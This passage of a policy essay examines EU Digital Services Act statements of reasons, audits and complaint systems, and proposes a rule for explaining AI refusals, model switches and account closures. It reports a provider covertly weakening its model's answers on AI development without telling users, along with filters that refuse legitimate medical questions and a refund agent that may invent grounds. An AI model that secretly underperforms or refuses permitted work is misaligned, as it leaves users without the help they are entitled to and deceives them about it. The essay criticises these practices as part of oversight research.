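| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 335 | 1,362 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 59,412 | 95,993 |
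| X | None | 20.87 million | None | 388,095 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | 210,933 | 418,761 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | Not given separately | Not given separately |

Together, the platforms reported about 794 million own-initiative restrictions, 169 million more than they had entered in the database. TikTok accounts for more than half of the difference. It often filed late, but entries for June also arrived during the period, so late filing explains the gap only if TikTok was further behind in December than in July. X reported 20.87 million own-initiative restrictions but entered none in the database. Nearly all of its roughly 220,000 entries concerned supposedly illegal synthetic media.

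#### Reconciling Snapchat's figures

An outsider can find a discrepancy in Snapchat's figures and rule out one explanation for it. Snapchat's report contains 19.79 million own-initiative restrictions, but the company submitted only about 2.45 million entries in total. Its own-initiative entries and its entries after notices add up to about that total, so no large group of entries is filed under another label.

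Labelling may explain part of the difference. In the report template, a restriction counts as own-initiative unless it followed an official order or an Article 16 notice. Snapchat may have labelled users' complaints that posts broke its rules as Article 16 notices in the database but not in its report. If so, moving the 1,752,577 surplus entries from "after notices" to "own initiative" gives the database about 2.44 million own-initiative restrictions and closes about 9% of the gap. Some 17.35 million restrictions, or seven of every eight in the report, would still have no entry.

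Late filing can't explain the rest, since Snapchat normally filed on the day of the decision. Some of the restrictions may have fallen under the exception for spam, or affected users whose contact details Snapchat didn't have. Snapchat may also have counted measures that don't require a statement of reasons, such as certain labels, or separately counted measures that it combined in one entry. Or it may have failed to submit millions of entries. Which of these happened can't be determined from the published figures, but someone with access to Snapchat's logs could find out.

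A rule for AI decisions could require the company to do this calculation itself. The company would start with the total number of restrictions in its report, subtract the number that fell under each exception to the publication requirement, and arrive at the number of published entries. It could still misstate the exceptions, but it would have to give a specific figure for each one, which an auditor could check.

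#### When the figures agree

Facebook's own-initiative figures in its report and in the database differ by about 7%, and YouTube's figures for advertisements differ by less than 2%. This is encouraging, but each company supplies both of its own figures, so a decision that its internal system misses may be missing from both.

Even when a platform's entries and its transparency report show the same number of decisions, they may differ on how the platform made them. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported a far higher share of automation for advertisements in its transparency report than in its entries. The template for transparency reports may contribute to such differences. One column is headed "Number of measures taken after detection with solely automated means", but the instructions describe measures taken "solely using automated means". If software finds a counterfeit listing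 and a moderator removes it, the removal fits the heading but not the instructions.

The reports also contain implausible figures, so a researcher should not assume that they are right and the database is wrong whenever the two differ. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even after adding every Dutch business and an average month's foreign tourists, Trujillo and colleagues could account for only about 28.5 million. Google complained in its report that the Commission's guidance on counting users was imprecise.

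YouTube also reported that its automated moderation of user content was 98.9% accurate but had a recall of 0.15%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software catches. If YouTube calculated both figures from the same items, only about 1.1% of them broke the rules, and software that flagged nothing would have been about as accurate. YouTube may have used an unusual definition of recall, but a reader who saw only the accuracy figure would have no reason to suspect that the software might be missing most rule-breaking items.

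These inconsistencies were on the agenda of the European Commission's workshop on 2 December 2026. The Commission says participants committed to publishing "the most accurate data possible". Its account mentions no specific platform, disputed figure or deadline for corrections. Researchers had documented contradictions between entries and reports from the database's first months, so a general promise is a modest result after three years.

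### Comparing entries with an election

Researchers can also pick an event that ought to affect moderation and look for its effect in the entries. Tessa and colleagues chose the European Parliament elections of 6–9 June 2024. Platforms had described election measures in their risk assessments, such as extra monitoring, dedicated teams and automated tools. If these measures led to more or faster restrictions, the change should be visible in the database.

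The researchers collected the 1.58 billion entries that eight platforms submitted for March to October 2024. For each platform, they plotted the daily number of entries and the average delay between posting and restriction. They separated the underlying trend from regular cycles and random variation, then compared the weeks before the election, the weeks from then until the European Parliament's vote on the Commission President on 18 July, and the months after. Most platforms submitted slightly more entries in the middle period.

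A short campaign against election falsehoods might not affect a trend, so the researchers also looked for sudden spikes. They ranked the spikes by how far each rose above the surrounding level and examined the top eight. They compared each spike day's entries with those from the two weeks before and after, by category, type of content, cited rule and use of automation.

This method can identify an unusual group of decisions when the platform has described them precisely. YouTube's spike on 30 September came from decisions about fraudulent advertisements, and LinkedIn's spike on 8 May came from decisions about illegitimate job offers. But TikTok's entries from 10 May showed little more than that it had suspended many accounts for breaking its guidelines. Facebook's entries on 29 September looked the same as on any other day, because it cited section 3.2 of its terms every day.

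Tessa and colleagues linked only one of the eight spikes to the European election. That spike came on 11 September, when LinkedIn restricted an unusual number of comments in the category for harm to civic discourse or elections, and people made almost all of the decisions. The link is weaker than the study suggests, because the category does not specify which election the comments were about. The dates are also unclear, because according to the study the comments were posted in mid-July and the delay was about 45 days, but comments from mid-July would have been about eight weeks old by 11 September.

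The study explains other changes less convincingly. A statistical test showed that the number of entries shifted on or around 29 June at five platforms and 19 July at three. The researchers then searched for news from those dates and suggested new EU sanctions against Belarus and a worldwide computer failure as possible causes. But something newsworthy happens on almost any date, and nothing in the entries connects them to either event. The evidence would be much better if the researchers had named the events and the expected changes in advance.

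Tessa and colleagues also could not explain why the election had so little visible effect on the database. The platforms may have changed nothing, or they may have taken measures that do not produce entries, such as adding fact-checks or watching for coordinated campaigns. They may also have restricted more election posts but reported the restrictions under a vague category. The Commission has opened proceedings against Facebook, Instagram and X over their handling of risks to elections and civic discourse, but the researchers found no sign of any such failings in the database.

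### What auditors can add

Article 37 requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, covering all their due diligence duties, including those in Articles 17 and 24(5), and to give the auditor access to their data and premises. The auditor can therefore compare an entry with the removed post, the log and the notice to the user. The auditor's opinion on each duty can be positive, positive with comments or negative.

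In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studied the first reports, which covered 19 services, and found significant discrepancies in how platforms carried out their transparency duties. She compares platform auditors to financial auditors, who examine a bank's procedures for spotting suspicious payments rather than every payment. The comparison is apt, but platform auditors have to develop much of their method themselves, whereas financial auditors have standards developed over decades.

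Every audit report in the first round except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Companies published most of the second-round reports in late 2025. In that round, KPMG counted 19 services with a negative overall opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one. Opinions on individual duties were much more favourable. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) shows that positive opinions on these duties rose from 72% to 79% between the rounds, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG audits platforms itself. The second round also included additional services, so the 19 services audited in the first round may not have improved.

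An overall audit opinion is little help in judging whether the entries are accurate. Snapchat received one of the two best opinions in the second round, yet its entries and its report for the second half of 2025 differ by about 17 million restrictions. These findings don't contradict each other, because the audit mostly or entirely covered an earlier period, but a favourable opinion doesn't prove that a platform's later entries are complete.

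Even an audit opinion on Article 17 may leave out the part users care about, which is paragraph 4's requirement that statements be clear and specific. The audit report on Google Play for June 2024 to May 2025 (Google, 2025) lists paragraphs 2, 4 and 5 of Article 17 as "not applicable". The auditor may have considered clarity when assessing the contents required by paragraph 3, but a favourable opinion on paragraph 3 alone could mean only that the statements had the right headings.

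X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) covered Article 17 but left out every duty for which the auditor, FTI Consulting, had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The lack of an opinion on a duty therefore doesn't show that the company complied with it, and a company that keeps poor records could receive no opinion on the duties it documents worst. The rule for AI decisions should treat missing records as a failure in itself.

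The company also chooses and pays its auditor. FTI's report on X was relatively critical, with negative opinions on matters that the Commission was investigating. X then replaced FTI, while the other companies kept their auditors, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (DSA Observatory, 2025). Other auditors could conclude that X wanted a more lenient auditor, though the change doesn't prove it. But Pornhub kept FTI after a negative opinion on its protection of minors. FTI gave the same verdict in 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). As of 1 December 2026, companies had not published all the reports from this third round.

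Audits are also slow. The second audit of X, published by X (2025), covered the period up to 30 June 2025. The 56 days in which X submitted entries only four times began the next day. Anyone with access to the database could see that gap as it happened, but an auditor would not report on it until the next audit.

### Checks on AI decisions

The consistency checks would carry over easily to published entries on account closures and on user-built assistants removed from a store. If a provider attributes a decision to a classifier version it had not yet released, the entry is wrong. Simple arithmetic can also test claims about human review. A provider that closes 60,000 accounts a day and claims that a person spent five minutes on each would need 625 reviewers working eight hours a day. If its transparency report lists 40 reviewers, one of the two claims is false.

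If a provider publishes only totals for refusals and model switches, accuracy is harder to check because outsiders can't examine individual entries, but they can compare the totals with events whose dates are known. For example, when a provider announces a stricter filter for medical questions, refusals under that rule should normally rise soon afterwards. If they don't, the filter may have failed, users may have changed their questions, or the totals may be wrong. Researchers should decide in advance what change they expect, and a regulator could then ask the provider to explain the result.

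Finding a decision that the provider left out of every record still requires an outside record, but a simple one can be enough. A researcher could save a store's public list of assistants each day and look for a published entry whenever an assistant disappears. Some creators delete their own assistants, so the researcher would have to ask them before calling an entry missing. For loans, credit bureaus usually keep a record of each enquiry from a lender. A regulator could compare those enquiries with the lender's reported refusals and approvals, after allowing for withdrawn applications.

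Private conversations leave no such public trace, but users have copies of the notices they received. A regulator could ask a random sample of users for permission to match their notices with the provider's records. This would reveal notices that the provider never counted and wording that differed from the published version. It wouldn't reveal undisclosed model switches, because the affected users would have no notice to share. To find those switches, an auditor could supplement the gateway's records with its own logs of requests from test accounts.

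An auditor should also trace published entries back to the log and the original material to check that they are accurate. To check that the published data is complete, the auditor should start from a closed account, an assistant that has disappeared or a user's notice, and look for the matching entry.

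## Connecting the statement to complaint and review

Auditors don't decide individual cases, so a user who wants a listing or an account back has to complain. Article 17 prepares the user to do this by requiring the statement to explain the options for redress (paragraph 3(f)) and to be specific enough for the user to pursue them (paragraph 4). Husovec reads these and other provisions of the Act as a binding principle that the whole process must be user-friendly. On that reading, a clear statement is not enough if the complaint form is unusable.

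### Three routes from one statement

Under Article 20, an online platform must give users at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. The period starts when the platform informs the user of the decision, so a platform that sent no statement can't reject a complaint as late. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must also give reasons for the outcome. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means, but the Act does not specify how much a person has to do.

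Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to any out-of-court body that handles such disputes and has been certified by a national regulator. The user does not have to complain to the platform first. The service costs the user little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must engage in good faith, but the decision does not bind it. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports that regulators in eight member states have certified nine such bodies.

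Users can also go to court at any stage, and only a court can force the platform to act. Court proceedings can be slow, as Danny Mekić found in his case against X.

Many people who receive a statement can challenge the decision only in court. Articles 20 and 21 do not bind cloud storage services or most small platforms, which is why Article 17(3)(f) requires information on complaints and dispute bodies only "where applicable".

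The reason in the statement should also limit what the service can argue later. If the phone's seller produces a receipt for the blue cover, the marketplace should have to send a new statement and give the seller a chance to answer it before rejecting the complaint because of the low price alone. Article 20 does not explicitly require this, but a rule for AI decisions should.

### How often users complain and win

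Users complain about only a small share of decisions. The table uses figures for January to June 2025 from Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The percentages are approximate because some complaints and reversals concern decisions from earlier periods.

| Facebook's decision | Number | Complaints per 100 decisions | Reversals per 100 complaints | Reversals per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
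| Removal of posts and other unpaid content, all rules | 23.8 million | 9.5 | 34.9 | 3.3 |
| Removal for hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 21.4 | 11.6 | 2.5 |
| Removal under the cybersecurity rules | 1.58 million | 2.6 | 93.6 | 2.5 |
| Removal of Marketplace listings for infringing intellectual property | 3.81 million | 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.04 |
| Closure of accounts | 108.7 million | 3.5 | 22.7 | 0.8 |

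Sellers in the position of the phone's owner rarely got their listings back. Meta restored 1,507 listings after sellers complained about intellectual property removals, or about one for every 2,500 it had removed. Nearly all the removals may have been right, or most honest sellers may have posted their goods elsewhere instead of complaining.

Facebook and Instagram took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints from users whose content or accounts they had restricted. Readers can't tell from this figure whether a person examined the evidence or approved a result from software.

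Reversal rates vary widely among other large platforms. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated from the reports for July to December 2025 that very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. The rate was 93.5% at the fashion marketplace SHEIN, 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes. Since the Act first applied, users have appealed 165 million decisions and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

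### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The reversal rate for complaints, which Maynard calls the closest thing the Act provides to a "self-graded error rate", is misleading because people who complain are not a random sample of the people a platform has restricted. Facebook reversed its decision in 94% of complaints about cybersecurity removals and only 12% of those about hateful conduct, but in both cases the reversals came to about 2.5% of removals. The rates per complaint differ so much because users were eight times as likely to complain about a removal for hateful conduct.

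Even the share of all decisions that a platform reverses does not measure its error rate, because some wrongly restricted users never complain, and the platform may reject good complaints or restore content that did break its rules. Meta warns in its report that some restored content was not removed by mistake, and that it does not restore everything it removed by mistake.

A better method is to re-examine a random sample of all removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that more than 90% of Facebook removals worldwide were correct, and that about one removal in ten across Facebook and Instagram was a mistake. If the EU rate was similar, complaints corrected only some of the mistakes. However, Meta assessed its own work, and outsiders can't check the sample.

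TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and reversed its decision in 46.2% of the complaints it resolved in the second half. Both figures could be true, because a platform that is right about nearly all its removals can still be wrong about half of the few that users contest.

### Whether better reasons change complaints

Specific reasons could lead to more complaints, because users would know what to dispute, or to fewer, because users who see that they broke a rule may give up. So we can't judge from the reversal rate alone whether a platform has improved.

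Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them by mistake, and sends generic reasons. If 20% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed complain, and 5% of the other users do, the platform receives 65,000 complaints. It reverses 80% of the wrongful removals that users contest and mistakenly reverses 5% of the correct removals that they contest. In total, it reverses 18,250 removals, or 28% of those contested.

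The platform then starts sending specific reasons, and only 2% of the users who broke the rules complain. Complaints fall to 38,000 and reversals to 16,900, so the reversal rate rises to 44%. The platform removes as many posts by mistake as before, and it helps no more of the wrongly restricted users.

The published figures can't show which effect is larger, because platforms sort complaints by the rule they applied and not by how specific the statement was. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had made its notices more specific for users whose content it removed after formal government reports, but it gave no figures on whether those users then complained more or less often.

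A platform could test this cheaply by randomly assigning users to receive either its usual statement or a more specific one, both meeting Article 17. It could then compare how many users in each group complained and how many won. Independent reviewers would also have to judge a random sample of the original decisions in each group. Otherwise the platform could not tell whether the more specific statements had helped the users whose cases it had decided wrongly.

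Vague statements can also put users at risk of losing the right to complain. Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily suspend the processing of complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them at YouTube. Many may have been justified, but users who respond to vague statements with several general protests may also appear to be abusing the system. A platform should have to check that its statements were adequate before it suspends anyone for submitting unfounded complaints.

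### What happens outside the platform

Few disputes reach an outside body. Maynard found that 14,989 did in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* gives the most detailed picture of what happens to disputes that users take to a certified body. The centre is one such body and covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It judges whether a platform followed its own policies, so it can't help a user who objects to the policy itself.

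From April 2025 to March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes and found about 12,400 eligible. By the end of that period it had made 10,285 decisions, after an average of 65 days. It examined the content in only 2,907 of these cases (28%), disagreeing with the platform in 1,714 (59% of those examined) and agreeing in 1,193. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform did not provide the content, and the centre decided for the user by default.

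If anything, the 28% figure makes the platforms look better than they should, because when a user complains that a harmful post is still online, the centre can sometimes open the link without the platform's help.

A default decision doesn't show that the platform was wrong. If we count default decisions as defeats, the platforms lost 88% of the centre's cases instead of 59%. Default decisions probably also inflate Maynard's figure for all dispute bodies, 85.5% of decisions against the platform.

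Platforms cooperated least over suspended accounts, which users contested more often than any other kind of decision. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions. The centre asks for the last item that led to the suspension, but platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, or send only the text of the user's profile. Eder and colleagues report that some platforms still struggle to track a moderation decision from beginning to end. A proper decision log would let a platform identify the post that led to a suspension.

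Winning a dispute does not guarantee that the platform will act on the result, either. Eder and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok's final handling of the content matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Eder and colleagues work either for User Rights or for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in a larger dispute system, but that hardly explains the difference between TikTok and Meta.

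User Rights also sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start, so that the platform can correct its decision before the body rules on it. This settled 35.8% of its completed cases overall, but more than half at one platform and only about 2% at another. The method is quick and inexpensive, but the user has to know what needs explaining.

Appeals Centre Europe and other dispute bodies want platforms to mention them in every statement of reasons. Article 17(3)(f) already requires this where Article 21 applies. A link beside the reason for the decision would reach far more users than a separate help page.

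### Enforcement so far

The main case about complaint systems concerns Meta. On 24 October 2025, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). One objection was that users could not attach documents to a complaint, for example to prove that a blocked Facebook page belonged to them (Ströbele Romero, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, 2026). Commission officials said they had received "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms, according to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*.

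Meta avoided a fine by offering changes. The European Commission made these commitments binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users who contest a removal or demotion will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files.

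This modest change is important because, without it, a Facebook seller could receive a specific statement, find the repair receipt that answers it, and have nowhere to attach the receipt. The new form does not ensure that anyone reads the receipt. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 360 reports of online censorship in EU countries this year, wants Meta to explain who will review the evidence and what part automation will play. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions.

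The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case does not mean it has found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content. The Commission has no other open case on Meta's moderation or complaint routes. The changes also do not alter the wording of Meta's reasons, although GFF has complained about that wording to the Irish regulator.

AliExpress made such promises before Meta did. In June 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from the company that covered its complaint system, among other subjects. In November 2025 Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened an investigation into whether X lets users appeal when it declines to remove content they have reported.

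The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over other duties, which concerned its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) covers transparency and data access, so it does not help a user such as Mekić get a better explanation.

### Who would hear a complaint about an AI decision

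Under present EU law, the answer depends more on the type of service than on how badly the decision affects someone.

| Decision | Who hears the first complaint | Who can review it from outside | What a reviewer needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider closes a chatbot account over the user's prompts | The provider, but Article 20 requires this only if the service is an online platform | A court, or an Article 21 body on the same condition | The passages the provider relied on, their context, and any internal definition of the rule |
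| A provider removes a user-built assistant from a public store | The provider, under Article 20 if the store is an online platform | A suitable Article 21 body or a court | The assistant's instructions and files, and the answers that broke the rule |
| An assistant refuses a request | Ordinarily nobody has a duty to hear it | In practice, usually nobody | The request, the earlier conversation, and whether a filter or the model refused |
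| A lender's or employer's system rejects an applicant | The lender or employer, if the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply | A data protection authority or a court | The application, the facts the system used, and any corrections from the applicant |
| A shop's AI agent refuses a refund | The shop | A consumer dispute body, where available, or a court | The order, the messages, the refund policy, and the shop's instructions to the agent |

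Even where Article 21 applies, the user needs a dispute settlement body certified for the subject. Appeals Centre Europe covers six social media platforms and no AI assistants, so the creator of a removed assistant would have to find another body.

The rights of rejected applicants and workers depend on which law applies. If a decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR and the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation but not to a new decision. The Platform Work Directive goes further by letting a courier or driver ask the labour platform to review a decision and requiring a written reply within two weeks. For AI decisions about people's income, a fixed deadline is a better model than a promise to respond "without undue delay".

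When a business uses an AI agent, the business should handle complaints about the agent's decisions. In a refund dispute, for example, the business wrote the refund policy, has the customer's order, and can return the money. The AI provider may have to supply its logs, but sending the customer to the provider would let each company blame the other.

### What the reviewer has to be able to do

A reviewer who sees only the final prompt and a label such as "deception" will probably uphold an account closure. Fake reviews that look suspicious in one conversation, for example, might make sense after the reviewer reads an earlier one about testing a spam filter. The provider should therefore give the reviewer the log record, the user's reply, and enough of the surrounding conversation to understand the prompt. It would also be sensible to hide the classifier's score until the reviewer has formed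 an opinion, because seeing a score of 94 out of 100 could sway the reviewer towards agreeing with it.

Outside review will fail if the provider can withhold the material, because a user whose account is closed may be unable to supply it. A rule for AI decisions could require the provider, with the user's consent, to give the material to the dispute body within 14 days or restore the account. This would occasionally restore a dangerous person's account. For a short list of serious risks, such as help with building weapons, the provider could keep the account closed but would have to justify this to a regulator.

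A reviewer can't always reverse a refusal. If a filter blocked the request, the reviewer can let it through. If the model itself declined, the reviewer can resubmit the request with the user's explanation, but the model may decline again. The provider might then have to send the request to another model or change the model's instructions, and a moderator usually has no power to do either.

### What a late reversal is worth

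If the marketplace restores the phone listing after 65 days, the seller has lost time and may get a lower price, but can still sell the phone. A nurse who asked about a dangerous dose during a night shift has no use for an answer 65 days later, and even Meta's median of 0.9 hours would be too slow.

Human review of every complaint would also be expensive. If a provider refused or redirected 40 million requests a day and users contested 1% of them, it would receive 400,000 complaints a day. Spending five minutes on each would require more than 4,000 reviewers working eight hours a day.

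Article 20's ban on deciding complaints solely by automated means is right for account closures but wrong for most refusals. When an AI refuses a request in a conversation, the user should be able to explain the request and get an automatic second look within seconds. The second look should not run the same filter on the same information, because it would probably repeat the mistake. The provider should publish how often second looks change the result, and people should check a random sample of them. The provider should be able to exclude subjects such as weapon-building, where a second look would let someone try again with a better cover story.

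The user should still get human review if the effect lasts, for example when a provider restricts a subscriber to a weaker model for a month or a filter keeps refusing legitimate questions from a hospital's staff. In the hospital's case, a reversal comes too late for the first conversation, but the provider can correct the filter before the next shift.

The value of reversing an AI agent's decision late depends on the task. A shop can refund a customer two months later with little lasting harm, but by then an employer may have filled the job. If a provider stops an agent after it has bought a flight but before it has booked a hotel, the room may be gone within the hour. The agent should immediately tell the user what it has bought and what remains, so that the user can finish the booking without waiting for a decision on the complaint.

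## Testing a version of the rule written for AI decisions

The published proposals for extending the Digital Services Act to AI mostly concern risks to society. In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), the legal scholars Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo propose applying the Act, or a special regime modelled on it, to generative AI, including standalone chatbots. Providers would have to assess systemic risks, meet transparency duties, handle reports of illegal content and work with trusted flaggers. In return, the more favourable liability rules for hosting services would cover their models' output. Bassini and Palumbo don't mention statements of reasons.

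*From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) calls for similar oversight of AI search, whichever product contains it. It recommends that providers disclose what is in their training data, how they shape the model's behaviour and how the model attributes sources, and that independent researchers get access to usage data. All of this describes the system in general, so a user whose question the system refused would still not learn why.

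The anonymous campaign No AI Lockout comes closer to Article 17. It calls for "a real review, a real reason, and a way back" for people who lose an AI account. Researchers have also designed record formats for AI, including TRACE, which Brandes discusses. TRACE records an AI agent's claims and evidence and allows no lasting change without a record, but it has no field for how someone can challenge the result.

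### A model rule

The rule below is an illustration, not an existing proposal.

| Step | Illustrative provision |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The provider of an AI system must inform a user when it restricts an account, a file or published material, refuses all or part of a request, deliberately weakens an answer, switches models, or stops an agent's task. A business that uses an AI system to help make a decision must inform a person whom it denies a job, credit, a payment or a refund. Measures with equivalent effects also count, whatever the ground. |
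| Statement | A short notice gives the measure, the rule and what the person can do next. If the effect outlasts the conversation or concerns money, work or access to an account, a full statement adds the facts, the explanation and every ground that would be sufficient by itself. An organisation that can't identify a rule must disclose that. |
| Automation | Both versions state what software did, what a person did and which system version was involved. A full statement adds the information used, the known error rate and who can overrule the result. |
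| Log | The organisation records the decision when it makes it. A system outside the deciding team's control separately records that it happened. The log for a full statement lasts six months and until any complaint is over, and the log for a short notice lasts 30 days unless the person preserves it. |
| Publication | The organisation publishes individual entries for decisions on public material and, without the facts, for account closures. For other decisions it publishes monthly totals by rule, system version and language. The regulator draws a random sample. Micro and small firms are exempt. |
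| Review | A short notice offers an automatic second look within seconds. A full statement offers review by a person within two weeks, then by an outside body with access to the log. |
| Withholding | The organisation may withhold details that would reveal a trade secret or help someone evade a safeguard, but not the fact that it took a measure. A regulator or court can examine what it withheld. |

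This rule drops Article 17's condition about grounds, so it also covers bans for living in an unsupported country and switches a provider makes because its servers are busy.

### Three decisions under the rule

In the first case, a classifier closes the account of the subscriber who asked a chatbot for forty product reviews. In the second, an engineer asks for help training a large language model, and the provider sends the request to a weaker model. Under present practice, the engineer might not find out about the switch. In the third, a shop's AI agent refuses to refund a pair of headphones.

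| | Classifier closes an account | Provider switches models | Shop's agent refuses a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Restriction of an account | Model switch | Denial of a refund |
| What the person learns | The requests at issue, the rule on fake reviews, the classifier's error rate, and that nobody read the conversations | Which model answered, which filter caused the switch, what set it off, and how long it lasts | The time limit, the delivery date the agent used, any other ground, and who can overrule the agent |
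| What the log contains | The conversations, and the classifier's instructions, version and output | The filter's version and result, with a separate gateway record of the models | The order, the messages, the refund policy and the shop's instructions to the agent |
| What the public learns | The measure, the rule, the version and the use of automation | A monthly total for that filter | Monthly totals, unless the shop is small enough to be exempt |
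| Who reviews it | A person at the provider, then an outside body | Software, or a person if the switch lasts | A person at the shop, then a consumer dispute body |
| What stays hidden | The score and threshold, and whether similar users kept their accounts | The filter's exact criteria, and what the stronger model would have answered | Unrelated instructions to the agent, and whether more persistent customers got their money |

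#### The closed account

This case looks most like content moderation, but the stated reason may be harder to confirm than for the phone listing. Anthropic uses classifiers that are themselves versions of its Claude model with special instructions or training, and several can check a conversation at once. A provider with this setup has to record which classifier led to the closure so that it can test the stated reason by rerunning that classifier several times without the forty reviews, much as the marketplace did with the phone's colour.

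Anthropic currently lets banned users log in to appeal and export their data, but it may restrict the export depending on the violation. A subscriber might therefore be unable to retrieve the earlier conversation showing that the reviews were test data for a spam filter. Under the model rule, the subscriber would only need to mention that conversation in the complaint, and the reviewer would look it up.

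#### The model switch

Anthropic came close to this case in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. It openly transferred requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable itself answered requests about developing the most advanced language models, but Anthropic deliberately limited how useful those answers were and didn't tell the user (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage that disclosed these limits in the 319-page system card, the model's safety documentation. The limits covered work such as building training infrastructure and designing AI chips.

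Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers protested, and within about a day of the release Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

Anthropic had weakened the answers without switching models. The model rule covers both practices, because a provider could otherwise avoid giving notice by keeping the same model and making it less helpful.

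Switching models can make a real difference to the user's work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of AI agents, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that Fable's safeguards diverted to it. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the switch may not explain the whole difference.

Anthropic's current notices meet part of the rule. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users see a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the response names the model that wrote it. The filters check files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. The model rule would require the notice to identify the file or web page that caused it. Otherwise, a user might keep rewording a harmless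 question.

The notice should also include how long the decision applies. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so one flagged message can affect an afternoon's work.

The rule is weakest against a provider that wants to hide a switch. Users learned of Fable's hidden limits because Anthropic disclosed them in the system card.

#### The refund

Suppose the customer asks for a refund on 4 November, and the agent replies that the 30-day return period has expired. The agent counted from 1 October, when the shop sent the headphones, but they arrived on 9 October. If the statement includes the date the agent counted from, the customer can answer with the courier's record of delivery.

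A true reason can still be poor advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) evaluates AI explanations of denied requests by testing separately whether the reasons are true under the policy and whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts given as reasons. Suppose the shop also refuses headphones without their original box. If the agent mentions only the date, the customer will find the courier's record and then receive a second refusal because of the box. The model rule therefore requires the explanation to include every ground that would be sufficient by itself for refusal.

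The study includes policies with explicit conditions, such as one that allows a request only if at least one permission applies and no prohibition does. A shop could write its refund policy the same way. As in the study, it could then have a second model list every change an explanation suggests, and check whether those changes would produce a refund.

The log has to include the shop's instructions because they may be the real cause of the refusal. If the shop has told the agent to reject every first request, the agent may decide to refuse and then look for a ground that fits. A dispute body can detect this by reading the instructions, while a customer can't detect it from a single refusal.

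### How many notices the rule would produce

Companies publish only some of the figures needed for an estimate. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had more than 700 million weekly users. CTV News reports that OpenAI reached a billion active users in July 2026. If the average number of messages per user stayed the same, they would send about 3.6 billion a day.

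The actual number may be higher, since OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. It may also be lower, because the billion includes users of OpenAI's other products. The estimate below assumes 3 billion requests a day.

The share of requests that a provider refuses, weakens or switches is less certain. Anthropic reported at Fable's launch that its visible safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests may be much lower. The 0.03% estimate for the hidden limits covers only one narrow subject. Neither figure includes requests that the model itself declined. The middle row of the table therefore uses an assumed share of 0.5%.

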